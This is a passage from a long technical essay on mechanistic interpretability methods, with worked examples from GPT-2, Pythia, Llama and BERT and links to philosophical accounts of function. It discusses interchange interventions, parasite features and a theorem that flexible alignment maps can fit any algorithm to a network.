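The case for an illusion is stronger in GPT-2. The hidden state passes through the MLP, which applies a nonlinear function, and also around it unchanged. No rotation of the MLP's activity can mix these two routes, so the boundary between them is a feature of the network itself. The reply also leaves the result with random weights unexplained. A direction that appears whatever the MLP's weights are is poor evidence of what the MLP learned in training.

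*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) instead compares the effect of a learned direction with a limit, the effect of swapping everything at the same place. The direction in the MLP exceeds this limit (46.7% against −8%), but so does the direction in the hidden state (140.7% against 123.6%). In the three-neuron network, the joined line has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden state. The comparison therefore does not divide the cases as Makelov and colleagues do.

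### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues recommended searching for directions in the hidden state between layers, which every signal at a given token must pass through. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that directions joining unrelated pieces occur there too.

They first imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with one added neuron that records the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. Yet intervening along a line at 45° to both this neuron and the direction that controls verb number makes gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

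Suppose later layers produce a plural verb when the number coordinate is above zero, and singular subjects have a number coordinate of −0.5. "The man" is then (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is (1, −0.5). Their difference is (2, 0), so swapping the diagonal component from "the woman" into "the man" adds (1, 1). The result is (0, 0.5), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are".

Sutter and colleagues call such a direction a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, along which hidden states separate according to a property of the input, with a steering direction, along which movement changes the output predictably. The two must be causally independent in the network's own computation. The illusions of Makelov and colleagues are a special case in which later layers ignore the discriminative direction and the steering direction is dormant. In other cases, later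 layers may use the discriminative direction for something else, such as using gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs, as when plural subjects move the hidden state along the number direction.

### When a map can join two directions

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature under three assumptions.

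1. Steering: there is a direction with a threshold δ_steer. Above δ_steer the output always follows one value of the variable, and below −δ_steer it follows the other.
2. Discrimination: there is a direction with a threshold δ_disc. All inputs with one value of the property lie above δ_disc, and all inputs with the other lie below −δ_disc.
3. Sufficient separation: the two directions do not lie on the same line, and gap/spread > (max + δ_steer)/(2·δ_disc).

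The gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary hidden state and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. The maximum is the furthest any ordinary hidden state lies from zero along the steering direction.

The proof constructs a map whose swap reads along the discriminative direction and writes along the steering direction. When the two are perpendicular, the swap takes the difference between source and base along the first, multiplies it by a factor λ and adds the result along the second. The third assumption guarantees that some λ is large enough to change the output when source and base belong to different classes, and small enough to leave it unchanged when they belong to the same class.

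Suppose one class lies between 1.05 and 1.25 and the other between −1.25 and −1.05, with δ_disc = 1. Ordinary hidden states lie between −0.5 and 0.5 along the steering direction, and δ_steer = 3. The spread is 0.2, the gap is 2.5 and the maximum is 0.5, so λ can be anything between 1.75 and 12.5. With λ = 2, a swap between classes moves the hidden state by at least 4.2, which is more than the 3.5 needed to reach the threshold from the far side, while a swap within a class moves it by at most 0.4.

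A swap under a rotation can't amplify the difference in this way, because it reads and writes along the same line. It can turn at most half of the difference along the discriminative direction into movement along the steering direction. In this example that is at most 1.25, so no line in the plane would reach the threshold. The paper's theorem for rotations therefore requires δ_disc to exceed the maximum plus δ_steer, and limits the variation within each class along both directions. (The published proof subtracts one direction from the other, which pushes the output the wrong way, but adding them satisfies the same bounds.) A rotation can find a parasite feature, but only if the inputs are much further apart along the discriminative direction than the steering direction requires.

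The earlier example of overlapping readings also used one direction for reading and another for writing, which transferred variable A without disturbing variable B. Being able to choose the two directions separately corrects for interference, but it also makes parasites easier to build.

Both theorems also require the network to give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, a premise the paper does not list. If the algorithm requires a plural verb after "the woman" but the model writes a singular one, the algorithm fails the intervention test when the same input is used as base and source, however well the directions are separated.

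### Gender, verb number and the carry

This gap matters for the first of the paper's two main experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested whether a search could make the subject's gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. All the subjects were singular, but the target algorithm paired masculine subjects with singular verbs and feminine subjects with plural verbs, which no competent model of English does. They trained on 400 sentence pairs, tested on 50 others, and counted same-gender pairs as successes if nothing changed.

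One experiment compared rotations with only slightly richer maps, which rotate the hidden state, apply an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates, and then swap one of the two. The rotations had some effect, but the richer maps shifted the verb much more strongly across the layers, most of all in layer 4.

Checking the model's ordinary answers would have ruled out this algorithm at once. That check doesn't help in the second experiment, a search for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, because the model answers over 99% of such problems correctly. The addition algorithm adds the ones digits, sets the carry to true if the sum exceeds 9, and adds 1 to the tens digit if the carry is true. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

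Researchers might expect to find a carry variable, and Mueller and colleagues included one in their benchmark. Rotations failed to align the carry in this model, but the richer maps succeeded with 34,400 training pairs, and worked best in layer 20. The usual interpretation would be that the linear step uncovered a carry that rotations had missed.

The richer maps' extra freedom is not always necessary. Sutter and colleagues repeated the search for gender and verb number in two other models, measuring the shift towards the intended verb form in natural log odds. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation reached 2.03 and the best richer map 2.83. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation reached 2.53, a twelvefold change in the odds, and the best richer map 2.46. They do not determine why GPT-2 Medium differs, but standard DAS, which searches only rotations, evidently does not always protect against such directions.

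### Charting the plane

To find out how the richer maps succeed, Sutter and colleagues examined the plane that each map had learned. They moved a randomly chosen test prompt to a series of points in the plane and recorded how the output changed at each one.

In the chart for addition, problems with and without a carry form separate clusters, but both lie in a region where the answer stays the same. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie to either side, along the other diagonal. The chart for gender and verb number has the same structure. In the comparison chart, for genuine agreement between subject and verb in number, each cluster lies inside the region that produces its own verb form.

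Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign of a parasite. The position of the clusters is better evidence, because stretching the plane changes its angles but does not move a cluster out of its region. If both clusters lie where the answer does not change, swapping both coordinates moves a problem without a carry to the position of problems with a carry and leaves the answer the same. Swapping only one coordinate changes the answer by 10. The plane of h1 and h2 in the three-neuron network behaves the same way.

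The researchers then removed the whole plane at layer 20, not just the learned direction. Results from the small network show that this is the right choice. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas it averaged 99.12% when they removed each of ten random planes instead. The loss is tiny, but it is more than twice the variation of 0.13 points among the random planes, so the plane may contribute a little.

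They also trained maps to use the carry to change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, even though no theory of addition predicts that a carry should add 7, for example. In another test, on reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", the richer maps made the topic of the review control its sentiment. Swapping the topic between food and entertainment made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other sentiment.

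### How secure the diagnosis is

The weakest part of the account is the phrase "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They offer two conditions that they believe are sufficient, though they say neither is necessary. The first is that the two directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

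The first condition can't be used for addition, the case that matters most, because the rules of arithmetic relate a carry to the tens digit and a competent model ought to connect them. The diagnosis therefore depends on the second condition, and the evidence for that condition comes from one plane in one layer.

Ablation cannot supply the missing evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, networks can compensate for what an experimenter removes. Since the search also succeeds with other amounts, it would probably have succeeded at adding 10 whether or not the network had a carry, so that success is hardly evidence for one. The success with other amounts is not evidence against a carry either, because a network with a real carry at layer 20 would presumably also have discriminative and steering directions, which a map could join to add 7.

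Layer 20 may also be too late to look. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) finds that in three-digit addition, from about layer 16 onwards, the last token holds effectively everything the model needs. If two-digit addition is similar, the model may have already used the carry to compute the tens digit before layer 20. The trace of the carry left at layer 20 would then still separate inputs but no longer affect the answer.

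Other work suggests that such information is present in some form. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that hidden states cluster by the digit of the answer, and within each cluster form layers according to the incoming carry. This arrangement is more complicated than a single direction for the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which uses linear methods to read features of addition problems from hidden states, warns that being able to read these features does not prove that the model uses them. Sutter and colleagues allow that the model may represent the carry nonlinearly. Their evidence makes a good case against the direction the search found, but a much weaker case that the network represents no carry.

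### Plausibility is the criterion they violate

Joined directions satisfy most of the criteria for parts. They are stable, since the swaps work on new names, sentences and sums, and manipulable, since swapping them changes the output. They also pass both halves of mutual manipulability, but through different components. Swapping changes the output through the steering direction, and changing the input moves the hidden state along the discriminative direction.

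These joined directions fail Craver's plausibility condition, which requires a part to exist in the system under normal conditions. Their pieces exist, but they are not normally connected. When the subject of an ordinary sentence changes from "the man" to "the woman", the hidden state does not move along the direction that controls verb number, although it does during the swap.

The condition has to hold for the variable in question, not just for the direction. Plural subjects move the hidden state along the number direction, so it is plausible that this direction holds number, but not that gender acts through it. For the same reason, a search for divergent representations may miss a parasite feature. The swap can produce a hidden state that the network also reaches from other inputs.

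Baumgartner and Casini propose blocking the other routes and checking whether the input still changes the output. This test gives different results for the line and the plane. If everything except the joined line is held at its base value, the test is the same as the swap, and the line passes. If the whole plane takes its values from another input, the output stays the same, and the plane fails. The plane version is the informative one because it includes both the variation that the input causes and the movement that later layers would respond to.

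The richer maps process two coordinates together, so they supply the plane to test. A rotation that swaps one coordinate supplies only a line, which lies in infinitely many planes. The investigator then has to split the learned direction into the part that ordinarily changes with the variable and the part that affects later layers, and swap both together. Makelov and colleagues could come close to this in the MLP because its weights determine exactly which directions have no effect on later layers. In the hidden state after layer 8, they found no direction that has no effect on any later component, so they had to use the three most important name-copying heads as a substitute for all later components. Applying the criterion there therefore requires some prior knowledge of which components use the variable.

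## Individuating a subspace by its function

To tell which piece of a learned direction carries a variable and which only moves the output, an investigator needs to know what the direction contributes to the network's answers. In philosophy, functional individuation means picking out a part by what it contributes to a phenomenon. The alternative is to pick it out by its structure, meaning its shape, material, location or natural boundary. An artificial blood pump differs greatly from a heart in structure but has the same function.

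Mechanists mostly individuate by function. Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson, for example, define a mechanism by what its components are together responsible for. According to Kaiser, a component of a mechanism only has to be relevant to one phenomenon, whereas biologists identify the parts of an organism by everything the organism characteristically does. Natural boundaries such as membranes also matter a great deal in identifying the parts of an organism.

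Interpretability has both structural and functional methods for choosing a subspace. Principal component analysis is structural because it depends only on the spread of the hidden states. DAS is functional because it chooses a subspace by the effect of swapping the values in it between inputs.

### Functions relative to an account

Cummins (1975) gives the standard analysis of such functions in *Functional Analysis*. He argues that a thing's function explains the behaviour of the system that contains it. Earlier philosophers had assumed that it explains why the thing is there, but Cummins objects that circulation cannot explain why vertebrates have hearts, since an artificial pump would circulate the blood too. Likewise, a subspace's role may help explain a network's outputs, but only the network's training history explains why it has that subspace.

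Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, quotes Cummins's definition. In slightly simpler words, X has the function of doing F in a system S, relative to an account A of how S can do G, if two conditions hold:

1. X is able to do F in S.
2. A adequately explains how S can do G, partly by citing X's ability to do F.

The heart has the function of pumping blood, relative to an account of how the circulatory system delivers oxygen. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, S is the network, G is giving correct verdicts, the account A is the high-level algorithm, and X is a subspace that may have the function of holding "x1 = x2".

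Almost everything depends on what counts as explaining an ability "adequately". Cummins calls an account interesting to the extent that the abilities it cites are simpler than the one it explains, different in type from it, and organised in a complex way. An algorithm whose only variable is the correct answer fails the first condition, because it explains the ability to give the answer by the ability to compute it. The natural algorithm for hierarchical equality does rather poorly on the second, because it explains one comparison by two others. Craver thinks these conditions are only symptoms of a good explanation. He proposes that stating a component's role means describing how it is organised with the other components in space, in time and in how they affect each other. For example, the heart pumps blood to the lungs before pumping it to the rest of the body, and the mechanism would not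 work if the stages were in a different order.

On this account, the role of a subspace has an input side, which covers what sets its value, and an output side, which covers what that value does. For "x1 = x2", the hidden state should take one range of positions along the subspace when the first two objects match and another when they differ, whichever objects they are. The verdict should flip whenever the value changes.

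Two subspaces can have the same causes or the same effects and still differ in function. A language model might have two subspaces that both encode that a subject is plural, one used to choose the verb and the other to choose a later pronoun. Or it might have two subspaces that both lead to a plural verb, one set by the noun's ending and the other by a word such as "three". An interchange intervention tests a subspace's causes and effects together, so a parasite feature can pass even though the network never connects its causes to its effects.

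### Finding a function or assigning one

In DAS, the experimenter writes an account of the mechanism before searching for a subspace that fits it. One may therefore suspect that the experimenter assigns the subspace a function instead of discovering one.

Cummins describes a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and happened to cast its shadow like the pointer of a sundial. Local people have told the time by it for centuries. He allows that this regular use may give the stone a function. But the function comes from the users and would disappear with them. A subspace could have a function in the same way, because an experimenter can use it to control the output even if the network never does.

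One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the search can fail. Geiger and colleagues searched the equality network for the identity of the first object and did not find it. Their scores in all three layers were between 46% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. With "x1 = x2" and "x3 = x4" as the variables, scores reached 100% in the first layer, but at most 67% in the second and 53% in the third. The experimenters chose the role, but their choice did not determine whether anything filled it, or in which layer.

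Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. With small hidden layers, the scores stayed at chance. The scores rose as the researchers made the layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, which gave DAS more to search through. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That is fair for the small networks, but in the oversized ones DAS gave a subspace a role that it had not acquired through training.

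Something can also fill a role without being the explanation. Cummins accepts that we can infer chlorophyll from photosynthesis, but only because chlorophyll is part of our best, and only, explanation of photosynthesis. Several algorithms can solve hierarchical equality, so inferring from correct verdicts that the network stores "x1 = x2" requires an argument that the other algorithms are worse explanations.

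### Equality and entailment

Another test in the original DAS experiments bears on whether a subspace with a given role is a single part. After finding a subspace for a relation between two items, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace. They used the second rotation to search for the identity of one item, with half of the dimensions available. If this search succeeded, the subspace might just store the two items side by side rather than the relation between them.

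They did this for the small hierarchical equality network and for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in a single word, which is more general in one of them. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". A negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether there is a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. Both networks answered every test item correctly.

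The table gives IIA for the first layer of the equality network and the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, over several sizes of subspace.

| Variable sought | Equality network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between the two items | 85–99% | 100% |
| One item's identity, anywhere in the layer | 49–52% | 93–96% |
| One item's identity, inside the relation's subspace | 50–51% | 97–98% |

Geiger and colleagues conclude that the equality network has abstracted the relation from the objects, whereas BERT's "entailment" is a data structure that holds two words. If so, a score of 100% can correspond to one part in one network and two parts in another, and we can tell which only by running the second search.

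The scores support the conclusion about BERT less strongly than they appear to. The second search looked for only one word, so the researchers inferred that the subspace holds both. They also computed the scores on the same pairs they used to train the rotation, about 10,000 for each of these searches. More seriously, the test may not distinguish a subspace that holds a word from one that holds the relation between two words. To avoid word pairs such as "car" and "tree", whose relation is unclear, the researchers picked a new word that was more general or more specific than the base's first word, and built the source sentences from the new pair. If this means that the source repeats the base's first word, then the source's own relation is always the one that the swap should produce. Suppose the base has "dog" and "poodle", which is not an entailment, and the source has "dog" and "mammal",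 which is. Copying the word "mammal" into the base should give an entailment, but so would copying a single yes-or-no value for whether the source is an entailment.

The scores fit this suspicion. The search for a word did better inside the relation's subspace than in the whole layer, which contains that subspace. This would be natural if the relation alone were enough to pass. A source with "animal" and "mammal" would settle the matter, because copying its relation into an example with "dog" would not give an entailment, but copying the word "mammal" would.

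The equality result does not have this weakness, since a stored relation evidently did not pass the test for an object. But the test rules out only the division that the experimenter thought of. Suppose the objects are numbers and a layer has two neurons. One holds the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, the other holds the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, and each is zero otherwise. The objects 5 and 2 give the hidden state (3, 0), and so do 9 and 6, so no search could recover x1. The sum of the neurons is zero exactly when the objects match, so a swap along the diagonal transfers "x1 = x2". Yet the plane still divides into two parts, "x1 is larger" and "x2 is larger", and a search for the identity of x1 would score at chance and miss them.

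### One part, several parts or a slice

The experiments were meant to determine whether a subspace is one part, several parts, or an arbitrary slice. It is several parts if it can be divided so that each piece has its own input side and output side, and one part if it can't. It is an arbitrary slice if it is only a piece of one part and other pieces would serve equally well.

Craver supplies a way to test for slices. He takes from Wimsatt a list of conditions under which a whole is nothing more than the sum of its pieces:

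- Rearranging the pieces, or exchanging them for others, makes no difference.
- Adding or removing pieces changes only the amount.
- Taking the whole apart and putting it back together makes no difference.
- The pieces neither help nor hinder each other.

The volume of a glass of gin meets all four conditions, but the circulatory system meets none, since kidneys cannot pump blood and hearts cannot filter it.

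Suppose two neurons each hold a copy of the same quantity and later layers add them. Copying either neuron from source to base transfers half of the difference, and copying both transfers all of it. In this role, each neuron does the same thing as the pair, only half as much, so dividing the pair does not separate different functions. A 300-dimensional subspace could contain a lot of this repetition.

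If BERT does hold two words in its subspace, they are more like the heart and the kidneys, which have different jobs. Exchanging their contents would turn "dog" and "animal" into "animal" and "dog", which reverses the entailment. We would learn nothing about x1 and x2 in the equality network by exchanging them, because a match does not depend on order. Instead, we have to replace one object at a time and see whether the effect depends on the other. The two coordinates of the clock face also depend on each other, but neither has a job of its own whichever axes we choose, so the plane is one part.

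### Many algorithms for one network

All of this starts from one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations would pass if one tried all of them. They trained networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

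They first took two candidate algorithms from 56 logical formulas for exclusive or, and tried every way of assigning the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They then started from the network and looked for circuits, which are subnetworks that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 interpretations in total.

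As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

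These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network can hold a value in two places, and then both explanations are true. A circuit with a superfluous connection also counts separately from the same circuit without it. Still, two different algorithms both scored 100% in one network. The method used only groups of neurons, so the freedom to rotate did not cause this result.

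Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations have to be unique. Any explanation that works will do for predicting or controlling a network, but understanding it may require more than the present criteria offer. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity would be enough, since it seems wrong to dismiss a quite different explanation because it involves one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out, or requiring it to pass several kinds of test. They also note that uniqueness may be impossible. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities but predict the same results.

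But some algorithms for the same task exclude each other. Exclusive or can be defined as true when at least one input is 1 but not both, or as true when only x1 is 1 or only x2 is. The two definitions suggest different intermediate variables.

| Input (x1, x2) | At least one | Both | Only x1 | Only x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
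| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a layer holds just "at least one" and "both", the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same hidden state. Under the second algorithm, copying "only x1" from (1, 0) into the base (0, 0) should make the output true, but copying it from (0, 1) should leave it false. The two swaps are physically identical, so one of them must fail under any alignment map. The first algorithm similarly fails on a layer that holds just "only x1" and "only x2", because that layer cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). A wider layer can keep more distinctions, which is probably one reason the counts grow so quickly with size.

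### When two interpretations are equivalent

Some pairs of algorithms may differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two algorithms for exclusive or are not equivalent, because the layer that holds "at least one" and "both" implements only the first.

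The criterion also sorts the algorithms for hierarchical equality. Any network that implements the algorithm with two variables, "x1 = x2" and "x3 = x4", also implements the one with "x1 = x2" alone, because an investigator can ignore the second variable. But a network that implements the shorter algorithm may not implement the longer one, since it could store the first comparison and keep x3 and x4 as they are until the end. The shorter algorithm is therefore a coarser description of the same computation and, as expected, both scored 99% in the same layer of one network.

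The case is harder when two interpretations share only some of their implementations. Sun and Toneva identify this overlap with the result of Méloux and colleagues, because a network in the overlap fits both interpretations. Sun and Toneva's criterion shows that the interpretations differ, but not whether one of them is wrong about that network.

Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They take two trained networks and make variants of each by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They measure how well a linear map can turn the hidden states of one variant into those of another. If variants of the same network are no more alike than variants of different networks, the two networks probably share an interpretation. The score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

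The researchers first measured congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John, it averaged at least 0.73 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

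This is useful evidence that algorithms leave a trace in the hidden states. It does not directly help someone choose between two algorithms that fit the same network, because congruity compares networks, not descriptions. Equivalence also depends on the level of detail and on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva illustrate this with two extremes. If the interpretation is the full circuit and only one map is allowed, only that circuit implements it. If the interpretation is a single box from input to output and every map is allowed, every circuit with the right outputs implements it.

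### Compatible descriptions and rivals

A pluralist would say that a network can have several correct functional decompositions. Wimsatt defended a similar view for biology. According to Kaiser, he held that different theoretical perspectives divide a complex system into parts whose boundaries do not coincide. He still called himself a realist, though one for a "messy world" whose order is local and piecemeal. An opponent would reply that if several sets of roles fit a network equally well, investigators have imposed them all.

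Having more than one function does not by itself support the charge. Cummins's definition makes functions relative to an account of a system's ability, and a system with several abilities can have several accounts. A heart pumps blood, and it also makes the sounds by which a doctor recognises a faulty valve. It has both functions, each relative to a different ability, and neither is invented. Success with roles that we know to be absent, as in the oversized random networks, would support the charge.

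Pluralism about roles is hard to combine with realism about levels. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues, against Craver, that if functions depend on an investigator's perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism. The same should hold for subspaces. If the role of BERT's entailment subspace is a matter of perspective, we cannot treat it as a plain fact that the subspace consists of two smaller ones for words, because the search found those by their roles too.

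Two algorithms are compatible if a single, more detailed account of the network yields both, and rivals if no such account exists. In the conjunction network, "holds the two inputs" and "holds their weighted sum" are compatible because the sum follows from the inputs. The two definitions of exclusive or are rivals in a layer with room for only one of them.

This suggests an experiment that ordinary DAS leaves out. An investigator can write one algorithm that contains the variables of two others, then swap a variable from each in the same run, instead of scoring the two separately. For example, suppose a layer holds P ("x1 = x2") and Q ("x3 = x4") along separate directions. The earlier algorithm uses P and R, where R is true when P and Q agree. Each description may score 100% when tested alone, if the map is flexible enough. In a combined algorithm that derives R from P and Q, setting R should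 leave P and Q unchanged. This is impossible at this layer, because the only way to change R while keeping P is to change Q. The combined algorithm passes if its R lies in a later layer, where the network has computed it. The two descriptions are therefore compatible as accounts of the whole network, but they conflict about what this layer contains.

The comparison with Lagrange and Hamilton therefore overstates how equivalent two algorithms with the same IIA are. No experiment could distinguish Lagrange's formulation from Hamilton's, because they agree about every possible observation. The two algorithms agree only about the swaps that someone has tried. An investigator can still try to tell them apart by swapping variables jointly, looking at what earlier layers write, or finding two inputs that one algorithm distinguishes and the hidden state does not.

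## Nonlinear maps and the proof that any network fits any algorithm

In many layers, no two inputs share a hidden state, so the hidden state retains all the information about the input, and a flexible enough map can compute any variable from it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues build on this observation to prove that, under five assumptions, an alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. Under this map, every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

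### What the theorem assumes

The theorem allows any invertible map at each layer, as long as separate variables get separate coordinates. It covers every swap in which the copied value comes from a run on a real input, including runs in which someone has already made such a swap. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could list them one after another, as one can list all finite texts.
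2. No two inputs share a hidden state at any layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output there is some hidden state that makes it the network's clear first choice, whether or not any input produces that state.
4. The network's order of computation can match the algorithm's. Each variable can have a coordinate that the network computes after those of the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
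5. The network solves the task, so it gives the algorithm's output on every input.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that gives the right outputs and is small enough to fit in the network. Within those limits, its variables can be arbitrarily odd.

### An implausible variable in the conjunction network

The conjunction network from the first section shows how such a map can work. It has two hidden neurons and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. One algorithm for conjunction first computes v, which is 1 if the inputs x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they match, and then outputs "x1 and not v". This is correct because if x1 is 1 and the inputs match, x2 is 1 too. But it is an absurd account of this network, which only adds two weighted sums and compares the total with a threshold.

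To align v anyway, we describe each hidden state by two new coordinates, v and a number that identifies the input. Pairing each of the four inputs with both values of v gives eight cells. Ordinary runs fill four of them, and the other four occur only in swaps, when v comes from one input and the identifying number from another. The map must translate each of these swap-only cells back into a hidden state. We can pick any state that is not already in use, so we pick states that give the outputs the algorithm predicts.

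| Base input | v in an ordinary run | v after the swap | Predicted output | Hidden state we pick | h1 + h2 − 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | false | (−1, −1) | −3.8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | false | (−2, −2) | −5.8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | true | (2, 2) | 2.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | false | (−3, −3) | −7.8 |

The base and source have the same value of v in eight of the sixteen pairs, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual correct output. Each of the other eight swaps leads to one of the four states in the table. IIA is therefore 100%.

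No swap along a line could achieve this. For example, copying v from (0, 0) into (1, 0) should turn the output from false to true. The hidden state for (0, 0) is the origin, so the swap removes the component of the hidden state for (1, 0) along the line. The sum h1 + h2 has to rise from 1.28 to above 1.8, but removing a component along any line raises it by at most 0.07.

The predictions in the table came from the algorithm, but the construction would have worked with any other predictions. There are sixteen ways to assign "true" and "false" to the four cells that ordinary runs leave empty. Each one defines an algorithm that computes conjunction from x1, x2 and v, and any two of these algorithms predict different results for at least one swap. With a suitable map, each scores 100% on this one network, so the successful swaps are no reason to believe one of these algorithms rather than another.

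The algorithm "x1 and not v" also has a simpler map, whose coordinates are x1 and v. Swaps under that map produce only hidden states that the network reaches on ordinary inputs, so even a ban on unnatural states would not exclude this variable.

### From the example to the proof

The proof extends the eight-cell construction to any number of inputs, variables and layers. It goes through the network one layer at a time.

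1. If a layer holds no variable, its coordinates stay as they are.
2. If a layer holds a variable, the map gives every hidden state that the network can reach a new position, chosen so that no two states share the value of any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole hidden state, and so contains enough information to compute the variable.
3. A swap combines coordinates from different hidden states. Because each coordinate identifies the state it came from, the combination determines what the base and the source were, and therefore which output the algorithm predicts.
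4. The map translates each new combination into an unused hidden state that gives this output.
5. The leftover coordinate preserves the values of the earlier variables for use in later layers.

Steps 2 and 4 rely on the fact that a line has more points than any list can contain. The reachable hidden states and their combinations are countable because the inputs are. But if a hidden state gives one output a strictly higher score than all the others, so does every state close enough to it, and this region contains uncountably many points. There are therefore always unused states left for the map.

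The proof assumes that the network's layers preserve the input and that some hidden state leads to each output, but it doesn't depend on how the network computes the output from the input. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, because the map depends on perfect information about every possible swap.

The map in the proof need not be continuous, so hidden states that are close together may end up far apart. Requiring a smooth map would not block the construction in an experiment with finitely many inputs. For any two finite lists of distinct points of the same length in two or more dimensions, some smooth invertible map carries the first list to the second.

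### How realistic the assumptions are

Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption, but hierarchical equality, taken literally, does not. In Sutter and colleagues' version, each object is a list of four real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are uncountably many such lists. A computer rounds these numbers, so the number of possible inputs is finite. But it also rounds the hidden states, and the proof requires uncountably many of them.

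Rounding invalidates the proof as written, because a 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values and cannot identify every possible text. The underlying problem remains, because a map for rounded numbers could spread its record of the input over many coordinates. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits of information, so a base and a source together carry less than 32 bits per token, while a hidden state of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288. In the conjunction network, the construction needs eight hidden states, and two 16-bit numbers can represent about four billion.

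The second assumption, that no two inputs share a hidden state, is the most important one. Two inputs do share one in the layer from the previous section that holds only "at least one" and "both". The theorem therefore doesn't rule out refuting some algorithms in some networks.

Language models probably satisfy the assumption more often than small networks do. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, satisfies it with probability 1 if its weights are random. For two inputs to share a hidden state, some random weight would have to take exactly one particular value, which has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair shares a hidden state is also zero. The proof assumes exact real numbers and does not cover weights after training. It also treats the hidden states at all tokens together,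 and Sutter and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds at a single token.

For the trained equality network, they relied on a search for two inputs with the same hidden state. They computed the hidden states of 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this ten times, and found no such pair. But some states were very close. In the third layer, the closest two states with the same output were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest two with different outputs were about 0.09 apart.

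Training therefore seems to push inputs with the same answer together without quite merging them. Under the theorem, a difference of 0.0003 counts as information like any other, because an invertible map can amplify it as much as necessary. But the difference may have no effect on later layers. A map that depends on it would then have the same fault as a parasite feature, because it would use information that is present in the layer but plays no part in the network's own computation.

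The third assumption, that every output is reachable, is trivial for a network that answers true or false. A language model may have tokens that no hidden state can make the most likely output, because its vocabulary has many more tokens than its hidden state has dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such tokens are rare in practice.

The fourth assumption excludes only algorithms that are too large for the network. For example, a network with three hidden layers cannot hold a chain of four variables, each computed from the one before. Any algorithm that fits satisfies the assumption, even if the network does not use that algorithm.

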